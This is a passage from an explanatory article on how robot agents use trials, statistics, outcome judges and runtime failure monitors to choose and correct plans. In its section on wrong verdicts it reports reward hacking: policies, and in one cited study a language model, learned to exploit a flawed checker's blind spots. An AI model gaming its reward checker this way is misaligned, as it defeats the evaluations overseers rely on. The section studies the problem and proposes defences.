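| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four damage conditions (all but the first and last rows), the robot needed a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. Each trial took about 8 seconds, including 5 seconds of walking. Only 2 of the 240 tests reached the limit of 20 trials.

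The map was essential, since ordinary Bayesian optimisation over all 36 numbers found no working gaits. But the map also limits what the robot can find. The researchers tested a robot arm under 14 damage conditions, and in 12 of them it always got its gripper to within 5 cm of the centre of a bin. In the other two it succeeded only 60% and 80% of the time, because the movements that would have worked were not in its map.

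The researchers also had to choose how far to generalise from one trial. They picked a setting in which each trial noticeably changed the predictions for about 10% of the map. When each trial changed 80% of the map, the robot needed fewer trials but was more likely to reject good gaits without trying them. In simulation, this lowered the median speed to 0.22 m/s, from 0.25 m/s with the narrowest setting. But with the narrowest settings, the search rarely finished within 20 trials.

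*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (Verma, Nair and colleagues, 2019) argues that even a handful of hardware trials is too many. Its system compares the damaged robot's sensor readings with those of a simulated healthy one, identifies the damage in a single trial, and passes the diagnosis to a policy trained on many kinds of damage. This is faster when the diagnosis is right. But the system needs a list of possible damage, which Intelligent Trial and Error does not. With two kinds of damage per leg and at most two damaged legs, a six-legged robot already has 73 cases to learn, and there is no correct label for damage outside the list.

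### Trials that change the robot or the scene

Intelligent Trial and Error returns the robot to its starting position after each trial, which is rarely possible in a collapsed building. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) describes a six-legged robot that learns while walking to a series of targets. The robot has a library of three-second movements, each with a prediction of where the robot should end up. After every movement, Gaussian processes correct these predictions, a tree search plans a route around the obstacles, and the robot makes only the first movement of the route.

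With one leg missing, the physical robot typically needed 13 movements per target in one arena and 18 in another. The same planner without learning needed 28 and 25. In simulations with several kinds of damage, the learning robot recovered 52% to 80% of its original ability, measured by the number of movements it needed. However, the physical robot relied on an external motion-capture system to track its position, and it was given the obstacles' locations in advance. Planning each movement could take most of a minute.

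Without resets, a gait may also do well in a short trial and then fail because of the position it leaves the robot in. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) addresses this problem in simulated six-legged robots. Before the tests, Kim ran candidate gaits for 12 seconds each and recorded how their performance changed. After damage, the robot tries a gait for at most 1.5 seconds and combines the result with a learned forecast of how well the gait will last, based on the longer runs. Between trials, it walks with the best gait found so far.

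Over 108 simulated tasks, this raised the quality of the final gait by 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a method modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error. The share of tasks that left the robot barely able to walk fell by 27.8 percentage points. The final gait was also better than with no change, but a score that averaged in the walking done during the trials was not clearly better. On a short mission, poor walking during the trials may therefore cancel out the benefit of a better final gait.

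Trials also wear down the robot. When Cully and colleagues ran ordinary Bayesian optimisation on their arm for comparison, they first checked each movement in simulation for collisions between the arm's parts, because hundreds of collisions could wear out the gearboxes. The best plan may also strain the hardware. Zhang (2026) measured this in *Nine Trials to Recover* on simulated soft robots built from a grid of blocks, with a fifth of their actuators disabled.

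These robots had no library of gaits. They tried three preset changes to the old gait, then six more chosen by Bayesian optimisation, and kept the old gait if nothing beat it. On a new set of 75 robot bodies, this improved the gaits of 69, even under the worse of two damage patterns for each body. It beat the cross-entropy method on 57 bodies. That method works well when a world model can supply hundreds of rollouts, but here it had only three batches of three. The new gaits strained the bodies slightly more than the old gaits did. When Zhang accepted only gaits that caused no extra strain, 48.7% of the improvement remained. This restriction applied only to the final choice, so it did not limit the danger of the trials themselves.

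*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a third source of candidates, a library of movements that a legged robot learns in the real world. If the robot is damaged, it can search this library with Intelligent Trial and Error, without relying on a simulated model of its body.

### How many trials it takes to tell two plans apart

A few trials were enough for the walking robot because each one measured its speed and the differences were large. Many plans only succeed or fail, and then luck has more influence on the results. If one plan works 70% of the time and another works 80%, then after ten trials of each, the worse plan will have more successes 22% of the time, and the two will tie another 18% of the time.

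A standard formula gives the number of trials needed for each plan, where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good plans, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Telling a plan that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time takes 7.84 × 0.37/0.01 = 290 trials of each. Telling 50% from 90% takes about 17, and telling 75% from 80% takes about 1,090. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials.

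At one minute per trial, including resetting the scene, the 580 trials for the first comparison would take almost ten hours. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) notes that each physical trial also needs an operator to set it up, reset it and score it. Even with a fleet of low-cost arms, the benchmark includes only about 30 trials of each policy on each task. When success rates are near 50%, 30 trials per policy can reliably detect only gaps of about 34 percentage points or more.

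An agent that only has to get the cup rarely needs so much certainty, because choosing a 70% plan over an 80% plan lowers its chance of success by only ten percentage points. *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) analyses the easier problem of finding, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, an option whose average reward is within ε of the best. For n options, a number of trials proportional to (n/ε²) × log(1/δ) is enough. An agent that can tolerate a shortfall of 20 percentage points instead of 10 therefore needs about a quarter as many trials.

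Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn that running ten trials, looking at the results, and running more if they are unclear invalidates an ordinary statistical test, because each look is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Five evenly spaced looks raise a test's false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. Their test allows for a look after every pair of trials, so experimenters can stop early when one policy is clearly better. It needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests that also allow for repeated looks. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this approach to more detailed scores, so a trial in which the gripper touches the cup but drops it could count for more than one in which it misses.

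These tests assume that the starting situation for every trial is drawn at random from the same set. If the first plan shoves the box out of the way and nobody puts it back, the second plan has an easier task. Running all the trials of one plan before the other also makes it hard to separate the difference between the plans from the effects of wear on the robot. Resetting the scene and alternating the plans in random order removes most of this bias, but resets are often why trials take so much time and labor.

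### Dropping weak candidates early

With several plans to compare, giving each the same number of trials wastes many of them on plans that are clearly bad. *Successive elimination* avoids this by repeating three steps until one plan is left:

1. Try each remaining plan once.
2. Compute a confidence interval around each plan's measured success rate.
3. Drop any plan whose whole interval lies below the interval of the current leader.

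For K plans that have each had n trials, one valid interval extends a distance r on either side of the measured rate, where

r = √( ln(4Kn²/δ) / (2n) )

With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every true success rate stays inside its interval throughout, in which case the method never drops the best plan. If three plans work 90%, 70% and 20% of the time, and the measured rates match the true ones, the method drops the 20% plan after 56 trials of each plan but needs about 960 trials of each of the remaining two to drop the 70% plan. The total is almost 2,000 trials, compared with almost 2,900 without early elimination. The method uses more than 90% of its trials to separate the best two plans.

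These intervals are wide because they have to hold however long the trials continue. A robot with a small, fixed budget of trials needs a method that aims instead for the best possible guess when the budget runs out. *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shahrampour, Noshad and Tarokh, 2016) compares several such methods. One of them, *sequential halving*, divides the budget equally among several rounds and drops the worse half of the plans after each. With eight plans and 48 trials, every plan gets two trials in the first round, the best four get four more each, and the best two of those get another eight each. The last two plans therefore get 14 trials each in total, compared with six if the budget were split equally among all eight plans.

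The risk is greatest at the start, since a plan that works 80% of the time still fails both of its first two trials 4% of the time. *Successive rejects* drops only one plan per round and keeps the results of earlier rounds. For both methods, the upper bound on the chance of choosing the wrong plan shrinks exponentially as the budget grows, but slowly when the best plans perform similarly. Shahrampour and colleagues found that dividing the budget differently among rounds could improve on both methods, although the best division depends on how many plans perform nearly as well as the best one.

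Simulation can help decide where to use physical trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses it when ranking whole sets of robot policies. Ten policies form 45 pairs, and the usual way to limit the overall chance of error is to give each pair a small share of the permitted risk, so each pair needs strong evidence. AnyRank starts by giving larger shares to pairs that a simulator or video world model predicts will be easy to tell apart. Once the trials settle a pair, its share passes to the others.

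If the simulator is wrong, the ranking may take more trials, but the chance that it contains any error stays below the chosen limit because only hardware trials can decide which of two policies is better. AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other methods with this kind of guarantee. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) also accounts for the fact that some trials require more resources than others.

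### Acting to find something out

Sometimes the most useful trial is an *information-gathering action*, which the agent takes mainly for what it will observe, not as an attempt at any of the plans. For example, the agent might move the camera or nudge the box to feel its weight.

Nudging a box to test its weight is useful only if the result could change the agent's choice of plan. Suppose the box is equally likely to be empty or full of books. Pushing it aside works 95% of the time if it is empty and 30% if it is full, while reaching over it works 60% of the time either way. Without a nudge, pushing is the better choice, with a success rate of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 62.5%. If a nudge reveals the weight, the agent can push an empty box and reach over a full one, which raises the rate to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 77.5%. This gain of 15 percentage points must be weighed against the time and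 risk the nudge adds.

If the nudge's result were correct only 80% of the time, the nudge would be worth 8.5 points. If reaching over the box worked only 20% of the time, the nudge would be worth nothing, because pushing would be better whatever the box weighed. Even then, an agent that always investigates what it is least sure about would nudge the box.

### Asking the model or asking the world

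Some facts are predictable enough that checking them isn't worth the effort. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, February 2026) proposes a rule for when to trust a prediction and when to check. The method stores observed facts separately from predicted ones. It can use predictions to rule out plans, but it approves a plan based only on observed facts.

A household robot might have to cool an apple and put it in the microwave. Whether a plan for this works depends on its *preconditions*, such as where the apple is and whether the microwave is open. Active Epistemic Control handles them as follows:

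1. A language model proposes several plans and lists the preconditions of each.
2. The agent picks a precondition it has neither observed nor predicted. A world model estimates the probability that it holds and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. If the probability is close to 0.5, or the uncertainty is above a threshold, the agent checks in the environment and stores the answer as an observed fact. Otherwise it stores the prediction as a belief.
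4. Either way, it discards the plans that conflict with the answer, then moves on to the next precondition.
5. When none are left, it takes the highest-scoring plan that remains. It approves this plan only if the observed facts establish every precondition, directly or by fixed rules of inference, and the plan's listed effects lead to the goal.

The world model uses only observed facts as input, so it can't treat a wrong guess as evidence for the next one. In the cup problem, the agent could discard the plan of reaching over the box based on a confident prediction that the box is too tall, but it would need more than a confident prediction that the box is light to approve pushing it.

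Let Q be the set of facts the agent has checked, and ε(p) the largest chance that its answer about fact p is wrong. If the final check itself is sound, then

P(the approved plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(p), summed over the facts in Q

If an agent checks five facts, each with at most a 1% chance of error, a plan it approves has at least a 95% probability of being feasible. This bound holds however inaccurate the world model is. But it covers only approved plans, and a wrong prediction may still lead the agent to discard the only plan that would have worked.

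The published algorithm also never goes back to check a fact it has predicted with high confidence. If the remaining plan depends on that fact and the observed facts don't imply it, the final check rejects the plan and the agent has to start planning again. This is safe, but replanning could use up much of the effort that the predictions saved.

Qu tested Active Epistemic Control on the 134 test tasks in ALFWorld, the text-based household simulation. It succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 98.3% for WALL-E 2.0, an earlier agent that learns rules from its failures. These figures are averages over six types of task, and the difference is too small to show that either agent is better. Active Epistemic Control did better at placing two objects (100% against 94%) and worse at cooling objects (95% against 100%). It also learns from failed attempts, and its success rate was 88% before this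 learning and about 98% after three or four rounds.

Comparing the agent with weakened versions of itself is more informative. When Qu removed the final check, so that predictions alone could approve a plan, failures rose from 2 to 9 and rounds of replanning from 3 to 6. When Qu kept the final check but removed the rule for choosing between checking and predicting, failures rose only to 4. Most of the benefit therefore came from requiring observed facts before the agent committed to a plan. Qu doesn't report how many checks the agent made, so it is unclear how many the predictions made unnecessary.

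ALFWorld, like the household benchmarks used for VEGAS, leaves out execution failures such as a slipping gripper, so a plan's feasibility is easier to guarantee there than on a physical robot.

Checking a fact can change the scene. Qu's agent may have to open a container to see what is inside, and each check uses some of the 50 steps allowed per task, so the agent records the answer and everything else it observes during the check. Opening a cupboard is usually easy to reverse, but nudging the box might tip over the cup behind it. When a check could have an effect that is hard to reverse, the agent has to treat it as a commitment too and compare it with the alternatives before moving.

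## Deciding whether a plan worked

After a robot arm reaches for a cup, the agent has a record of camera images, joint angles and the distance between the arm's fingers. The record contains no label for success or failure, so an outcome judge has to decide whether the attempt worked. Whatever the agent later does with the trial, such as comparing two plans or learning from the attempt, depends on that verdict.

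The simplest way to decide whether a plan worked is to apply a hand-written rule to sensor readings. For the cup, the rule might require that for ten readings in a row the fingers are 6 to 9 cm apart and the gripper is at least 10 cm above the table. A gripper that closed on nothing would fail because its fingers would be 0 cm apart, and requiring ten readings filters out flicker in the sensor. But the rule would also count the plan as a success if the arm picked up a sugar jar of the same width.

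A learned success classifier, a network trained on labeled attempts, can judge whether a plan worked. A general vision-language model can watch the video and judge whether the robot followed the instruction, without any training on robot failures. A person can also judge the attempt.

| Judge | What it works from | What it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor rule | Finger gap, force, joint angles; in a simulator, exact positions | Anything the rule leaves out, such as the wrong object | An engineer's time for each task, then almost nothing |
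| Learned classifier | Usually images and the instruction | Failures, robots and camera angles unlike its training data | Thousands of labelled attempts, then little per verdict |
| General vision-language model | Video frames and the instruction | Small gaps, weak contact, events between frames | One call to a large model per verdict |
| Person | The video or the scene itself | Brief contacts, hidden objects | Someone's attention for every attempt |

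### How accurate the judges are

In a simulator, rules can be very accurate because they can use the position of every object. In *SafeStage* (2026), a safety benchmark, automatic evaluators and people judged the same 240 runs. People agreed with 95.8% of the evaluators' "unsafe" verdicts, and the evaluators caught 98.8% of the runs that people called unsafe. Some disagreements may be human errors, since a brief contact is hard to see in a video.

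A physical robot doesn't have this access, so many recent judges work from video. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, fine-tuned a vision-language model on about 52,600 labelled attempts. The resulting judge takes the instruction, ten evenly spaced images and the last image from any other camera. It computes a score z₁ for the answer "true" and z₀ for "false", and (apart from a tiny correction) the probability of success is

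p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₀)/0.9))

Anything above 0.5 counts as a success. Chen compared judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge labels correctly, so guessing scores 50%:

| Judge | Familiar type of robot (268 attempts) | Unfamiliar labs and robots (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The same model before robot training | 88.1% | 79.4% |
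| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The last three models received only four images, so comparing RoboJev with them isn't quite fair. Measured against RoboJev's own starting model, which is a fair comparison, the extra training gained seven points on the familiar robot and nothing elsewhere. The probabilities also became less trustworthy on unfamiliar robots, where they differed from the real success rates by about 15 points on average, up from 3. RoboJev takes 0.26 seconds per verdict and costs about $0.19 in computing per thousand verdicts.

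*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found a similar ceiling with different data. It tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, no judge got above 60%. All five judges fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from, though two were only slightly worse.

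One of those five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. But 79.7% of the attempts in its original test were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. On a balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

The general models, by contrast, seem to favor answering "success" when the evidence is unclear. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the written reasoning of one of them, Gemma-4-31B, often included a doubt before the model answered "success" anyway. In one video the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, yet the model's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. Longer reasoning probably wouldn't fix this, because the wrong answers already came with longer reasoning than the right ones. Cropping the video to the part needed to judge the outcome raised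 Gemini's score slightly, from 77.3% to 79.7%.

Human judgment is the usual reference for deciding whether a plan worked, but it is imperfect too. One person who labelled 200 videos from public robot datasets for Chen found 65 too unclear to judge. In *RoboGaze* (2026), which uses generated robot videos, trained annotators agreed on whether a clip contained a failure with a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the clips contained failures, that kappa would mean two annotators agreed on 87% of all clips.

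### When most attempts fail

A judge can have low error rates and still be wrong about many of the successes it reports. Suppose the arm makes 1,000 attempts and 20% succeed. The judge catches 95% of the successes but also passes 10% of the failures:

| | Judge says "success" | Judge says "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real successes | 190 | 10 |
| 800 real failures | 80 | 720 |

Of the 270 "success" verdicts, 80 (30%) are wrong. The same judge would be wrong in about 10% of its "success" verdicts if half the attempts succeeded, and in about 67% if one in twenty did. A robot learning a new task therefore gets its least reliable "success" verdicts at the start, when it succeeds least often.

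Real judges can be less accurate than the one in the example. *OSCAR* (2026) reports a check of a vision-language judge against human labels on 100 real robot clips, half of them successes. The judge labeled 10% of the failures as successes, the same share as in the example, but recognized only 66% of the successes. If the true success rate were 20%, 38% of its "success" verdicts would be wrong. Its estimate of the overall success rate would still be 21%, because the failures it passed would nearly offset the successes it missed, as happened with the world model DreamTrue. At a true rate of 50%, it would miss more successes than it passed failures, and its estimate would be 38%.

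### What an agent learns from wrong verdicts

Suppose the arm now trains itself by copying every attempt that the judge passed. With the judge from the table, 30% of the attempts it copies are failures. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) calls these false successes and notes that the policy cannot detect that the behaviour it is imitating ended badly.

The harm from this depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes. If its errors are random, every failure has a 10% chance of passing. A policy that copies the passed attempts perfectly will succeed 70% of the time after one round. In the second round, the judge again rejects 90% of the remaining failures, and success rises to 96%.

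But suppose the judge rejects every failure except grabbing the sugar jar, which makes up 10% of failures and always passes. The first round seems to go just as well, with success rising from 20% to 70%, but the other 30% of attempts are now all jar grabs. The success rate based on the judge's verdicts would be 96% at this point. A second round lowers actual success slightly, to 69%, because the judge passes every jar grab but only 95% of the correct grasps.

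*CriticHack* (2026) found this pattern in a simulated robot. Training a policy on scores from Robometer, a learned reward model, raised both task success and wrong-object failures, while training on the simulator's own completion signal raised only success. Checking that Robometer could tell successes from failures and that the policy was improving would not have revealed the problem. Robometer was already an improvement on an earlier model, RoboReward, which often gave its top score of 5 out of 5 when the robot handled the wrong object (*Robometer*, 2026).

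A blind spot does this much damage only if the policy happens to find it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the same problem in language models. When a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", training reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model didn't learn to exploit a false acceptance of this kind when it occurred only half the time.

Wrong verdicts can also do harm within a single task. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) studied systems in which a vision-language model gives a robot one command at a time and a success detector decides when to move on. The researchers deliberately corrupted the detector. Performance didn't suffer at an error rate of 10%, but at higher rates false successes reduced it much more than false failures did, probably because the system moved on before the robot had finished. The false failures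 were independent of each other, so the next check usually corrected them, whereas a real detector that misses a success once may keep missing it.

A judge's error rates can also change as the policy improves, even if the judge is fixed. In the sugar jar example, the share of failures that the judge passes rises from 10% to 100% after one round, because only the failures it can't detect are left. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) reports that an improved policy's remaining failures can be harder for a fixed visual judge to detect. A judge tested only at the start of training may therefore need retesting.

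*No Free Checker* (2026) proposes scoring each new version of a policy once with the judge it trained on and once with a panel of judges it has never trained on. A policy that has only learned to satisfy its own judge should fail the panel, if the panel doesn't make the same mistakes as that judge. In FailBench, different judges often made different mistakes. Of the attempts that at least one of two judges got wrong, both got 28% wrong on average. Still, a majority vote of the three best judges scored only 78% overall and 55% on assembly, while the best judge alone scored 76% overall.

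### Catching a failure while it happens

Chen and colleagues write in their survey of embodied agents that a verdict has to arrive while stopping, replanning or asking for help can still change the outcome. A *runtime monitor* therefore rescores the attempt at every moment and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A low threshold brings earlier alarms but also interrupts more attempts that would have worked. With a high threshold, the alarm may come too late to prevent a failure, such as a cup tipping over.

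Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, built a monitor that estimates how much of the task is left. They took the internal activations of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, during successful demonstrations and fitted a linear formula that predicts the share of time remaining. Suppose successful reaches for the cup take 20 seconds on average. After 10 seconds, the share remaining should be 0.5. If the formula gives 0.8, the arm is behind by 0.3, which would trigger the alarm if the threshold were 0.25.

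They tested it on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, against monitors that had also trained on failed runs. With thresholds at which 5% of successful runs cause a false alarm, the monitors had caught these shares of the failures as the runs went on:

| Monitor | After 25% of the run | After 50% | After 75% | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE-MLP | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
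| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

SAFE-MLP caught the most failures in the end but was slow to do it, with an average alarm three-quarters of the way through. Bhardwaj and colleagues express the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

false-alarm rate + λ × average detection time

where λ sets how much an earlier alarm is worth. The average covers only the failures that the monitor detects, so a monitor that caught a few easy failures early and missed all the rest would look excellent. The shares in the table are more informative.

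The base rate has the opposite effect here. The progress probe becomes more of a nuisance as the robot improves, because a larger share of its alarms are false. At these error rates, that share rises from about 7% when the policy fails half the time to 41% when it fails one time in ten.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitor on a real robot arm, measuring how often it gave a higher score to a moment after a failure had begun than to a normal moment. It did so 78% of the time overall, where chance is 50%, but only 26% of the time when the task was to pour coffee beans without spilling. A few spilled beans take up very little of the image, and beans can spill even when the robot's actions look normal.

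A common method for setting the threshold, *conformal prediction*, needs only successful runs. For example, a designer can record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these peaks. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, provided conditions haven't changed. The method doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch, or how soon.

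*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds in this way for two signals and raises an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. One measures how unusual the policy's internal activations are compared with its training data. The other measures how closely each new series of planned movements matches the unfinished part of the last one, since a policy whose plans keep changing is often about to fail. On six real tasks, each signal did well on some and poorly on others, and the combination was more reliable than either alone.

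When monitors are combined, though, their false alarms add up as well. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a check on the consistency of planned movements caught 99% of erratic failures. Combined with a vision-language model that analyzed the video, it caught every failure, but false alarms rose to 13%. When the vision-language model received a single image instead of a video, it tended to classify attempts as failures just because the time was up.

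It is also hard to tell when an alarm is late, because most datasets label only whole runs, and a failed run may begin with many normal movements. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through 500 simulated runs for each of three policies, frame by frame, and marked where the robot first went off course. If it recovered and finished the task, they also marked where it recovered, so a successful run could contain a stretch of failure.

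Their detector learned from a small number of these detailed labels. On unfamiliar tasks with the policy π0, it ranked a failing moment above a normal one 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for SAFE-MLP, which learns from whole-run labels. With OpenVLA, the detector scored 63.0%, slightly below SAFE-MLP.

### What a single success rate hides

Knowing where an attempt failed is also useful after it has ended. *PACE-Bench* (Ly and Le, 2026) introduced the physical-interaction attribution benchmark, which splits a manipulation attempt into stages. It does this using hand-written rules, much like the one for the cup, and the simulator's exact state, which the robot's policy never receives. For example, the gripper counts as holding an object only after three positive readings in a row, and as having released it only after five negative ones.

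Three policies attempted the same 380 episodes from the same starting positions. The rate for each stage covers only the cases where that stage applied:

| Stage | π0.5 | UniVLA | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach the object | 99.5% | 99.3% | 93.6% |
| Make contact | 97.9% | 97.9% | 93.2% |
| Grasp within 40 time steps of contact | 94.0% | 91.0% | 84.7% |
| Keep hold for at least 10 time steps | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
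| Object in the right place at the end, after a grasp | 98.5% | 94.6% | 88.9% |
| **Whole task** | **97.4%** | **90.8%** | **71.1%** |

(π0.5 can do better on the whole task than on grasping because a late grasp fails the grasp measure but can still lead to success.)

OpenVLA's overall success rate is 26 points lower than π0.5's, but it holds objects just as well once it has grasped them. Of its 110 failures, 56 came before it had a proper grasp, 33 came while it was placing the object, and only one came from losing hold. More training on holding would therefore do little to improve its success rate.

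The matched episodes also show which failures make up the difference between two policies. UniVLA succeeded in 97 episodes where OpenVLA failed, and OpenVLA succeeded in 22 where UniVLA failed, a net advantage of 75. Ly and Le sorted these episodes by the first stage that the losing policy missed, and about 60% of the net advantage came from the stages up to and including the grasp. Between π0.5 and UniVLA, the net advantage was only 25 episodes, and placement accounted for 36% of it, the largest identified share. This second breakdown is uncertain because the rules couldn't classify 32% of the net advantage.

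The first missing stage isn't necessarily the cause of a failure. An arm may never touch the cup because of an error in estimating the distance or in interpreting the instruction, and both count as missing contact. The rules also left 14.5% to 25.7% of failed episodes unclassified, depending on the policy. Ly and Le have not yet checked the stage labels against human judgments.

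## How feedback corrects the agent's predictions

A *prediction error* is the gap between the result an agent predicted and the result it observed. If an agent predicts that its robot arm will push a box 10 cm and the box moves 6 cm, the error is −4 cm. If it predicts that the arm will lift a cup but the fingers close on nothing, the error can't be measured this way, but the agent can still compare the two outcomes. In both cases, the agent must record its prediction before it acts so that it can compare the prediction with the result.

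Prediction errors can be useful even when a plan works. The arm may get the cup even though the box moved less than expected, and an outcome judge would correctly report a success. The error still shows that the model of the box is wrong, which could matter the next time the arm has to push the box further.

### Finding the cause

An error alone doesn't show what caused it. When a grasp fails, the cup may have been 2 cm to the left of its estimated position, the surface may have been more slippery than modeled, or the planned approach angle may have been bad. The model may also have been correct, if it predicted that one attempt in ten would fail and this was one of those failures. Working out which of these happened is the *attribution problem*, and a wrong answer leads the agent to correct something that was already right.

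A failure can also come from a step that the agent can't adjust. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *RobotUse*, give the example of a program that calls a ready-made grasping function. If the function picks a bad spot on the object, the program can call it again but can't choose a different spot. Their system lets a language model point to a target in the camera image, choose among several grasps and preview the gripper's position before other software computes the movement. In one simulated task, the agent found a 27 mm offset over a box of butter and shifted the gripper 20 mm before closing it.

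The agent can use Bayes' rule to weigh possible causes. It multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the observed result if that explanation is true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

A grasp can fail through bad luck even when the arm's model is correct. Suppose the model gives a grasp a 90% chance of success, and the arm assigns a 95% probability to the model still being correct. The other 5% covers a change, such as a loose finger, that cuts the chance of success to 20%. After one failure, multiplying each prior probability by the chance of failure gives 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for the old model and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for a change, so the probability of a change is 30%. An arm that rewrote its model after a single failure would therefore usually be wrong. If the next grasp also fails, the probability of a change rises to 77%.

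### A slippery cup or a heavy one

Now suppose the arm grips the cup, but the cup slides out as the arm lifts it. It could be slippery or heavy. Two fingers that each press with force F can hold a cup of mass m only if

2μF ≥ mg

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 m/s². A light, slippery cup with a mass of 0.3 kg and a μ of 0.25 needs a force of 5.9 newtons. So does a heavy cup with a mass of 0.6 kg and a μ of 0.5. A gripper that presses with 5 newtons will drop both.

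The slip shows only that the mass is too large for the friction. If the arm initially assigned a probability of 60% to "slippery" and 40% to "heavy", those probabilities should stay the same after the slip, and repeating the same lift won't help. The arm needs an observation that is more likely under one explanation than the other, such as a reading from a force sensor in the wrist. Suppose the sensor gives a high reading before the slip 70% of the time with a heavy cup and 10% of the time with a light, slippery one. After a high reading, multiplying each initial probability by the matching sensor rate gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for heavy and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for slippery, which rescale to 82% and 18%.

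Whether the cup was slippery or heavy matters because the arm could dry a slippery cup but might need a second arm to lift a heavy one. The first explanation would also apply to wet cups in future, and the second to full ones.

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the explanations the agent has listed. If the fingers had caught the cup off-centre, the calculation would still split 100% between "heavy" and "slippery", and the arm would correct for the wrong problem.

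### Three places to store a correction

Once the agent has settled on a cause, it can store the correction in a neural network's weights, in an estimate of a physical quantity such as mass, or in text that a fixed model reads before it acts.

| Place | How fast it learns | How far it generalises | What a wrong correction can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Usually hours of data, then training | Potentially to new objects and scenes | Predictions about unrelated situations, which depend on the same weights |
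| Physical estimates | One or a few measurements | To every plan that involves this object | Every plan that uses the estimate |
| Text or memory | As soon as the agent writes it | To any task where the agent retrieves it and the model applies it sensibly | Any later task that retrieves it, until someone deletes or revises it |

Where a correction is stored also determines how to test whether it helped. Huang and colleagues recommend removing the correction and running the same tasks again, which means clearing the memory if the correction is stored there, or restoring the old weights if it changed them.

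### Corrections in the weights

Training changes a network's weights in the direction that reduces its prediction error. A toy model with a single weight w shows how. It predicts that a box will move w times as far as the gripper pushes, and w starts at 1. When a 10 cm push moves the box only 6 cm, a learning rate of 0.001 gives

w ← w + 0.001 × (observed − predicted) × push = 1 + 0.001 × (−4) × 10 = 0.96

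The next prediction for a 10 cm push is 9.6 cm, and after ten such pushes it is 7.4 cm. Small steps keep one odd result from changing the model too much, but they slow learning. The same w applies to every box, so predictions for empty boxes, which do move 10 cm, get worse. A large network can learn to tell full boxes from empty ones, but only if its training data include both.

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm play with objects on its own to give a world model more failures to learn from. A vision-language model proposes a task, such as stacking one block on another, and a vision-language-action model (the policy) attempts it. The proposals deliberately vary in wording, because unusual wording makes the policy less predictable and leads to more missed grasps, slips and collisions. Limits on the joints keep the arm within a safe area, and when an object drifts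 towards the edge, the next task is to bring it back. The system could run for up to eight hours without supervision.

The researchers collected 30 hours of play and used it to fine-tune a video world model, which took two days on eight graphics processors. They then compared its predictions with more than 500 real clips, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a neural network. Lower is better:

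| Training data | Successful attempts | Missed grasps | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours of human demonstrations | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| 6 hours of robot play | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
| 30 hours of robot play | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.072 |

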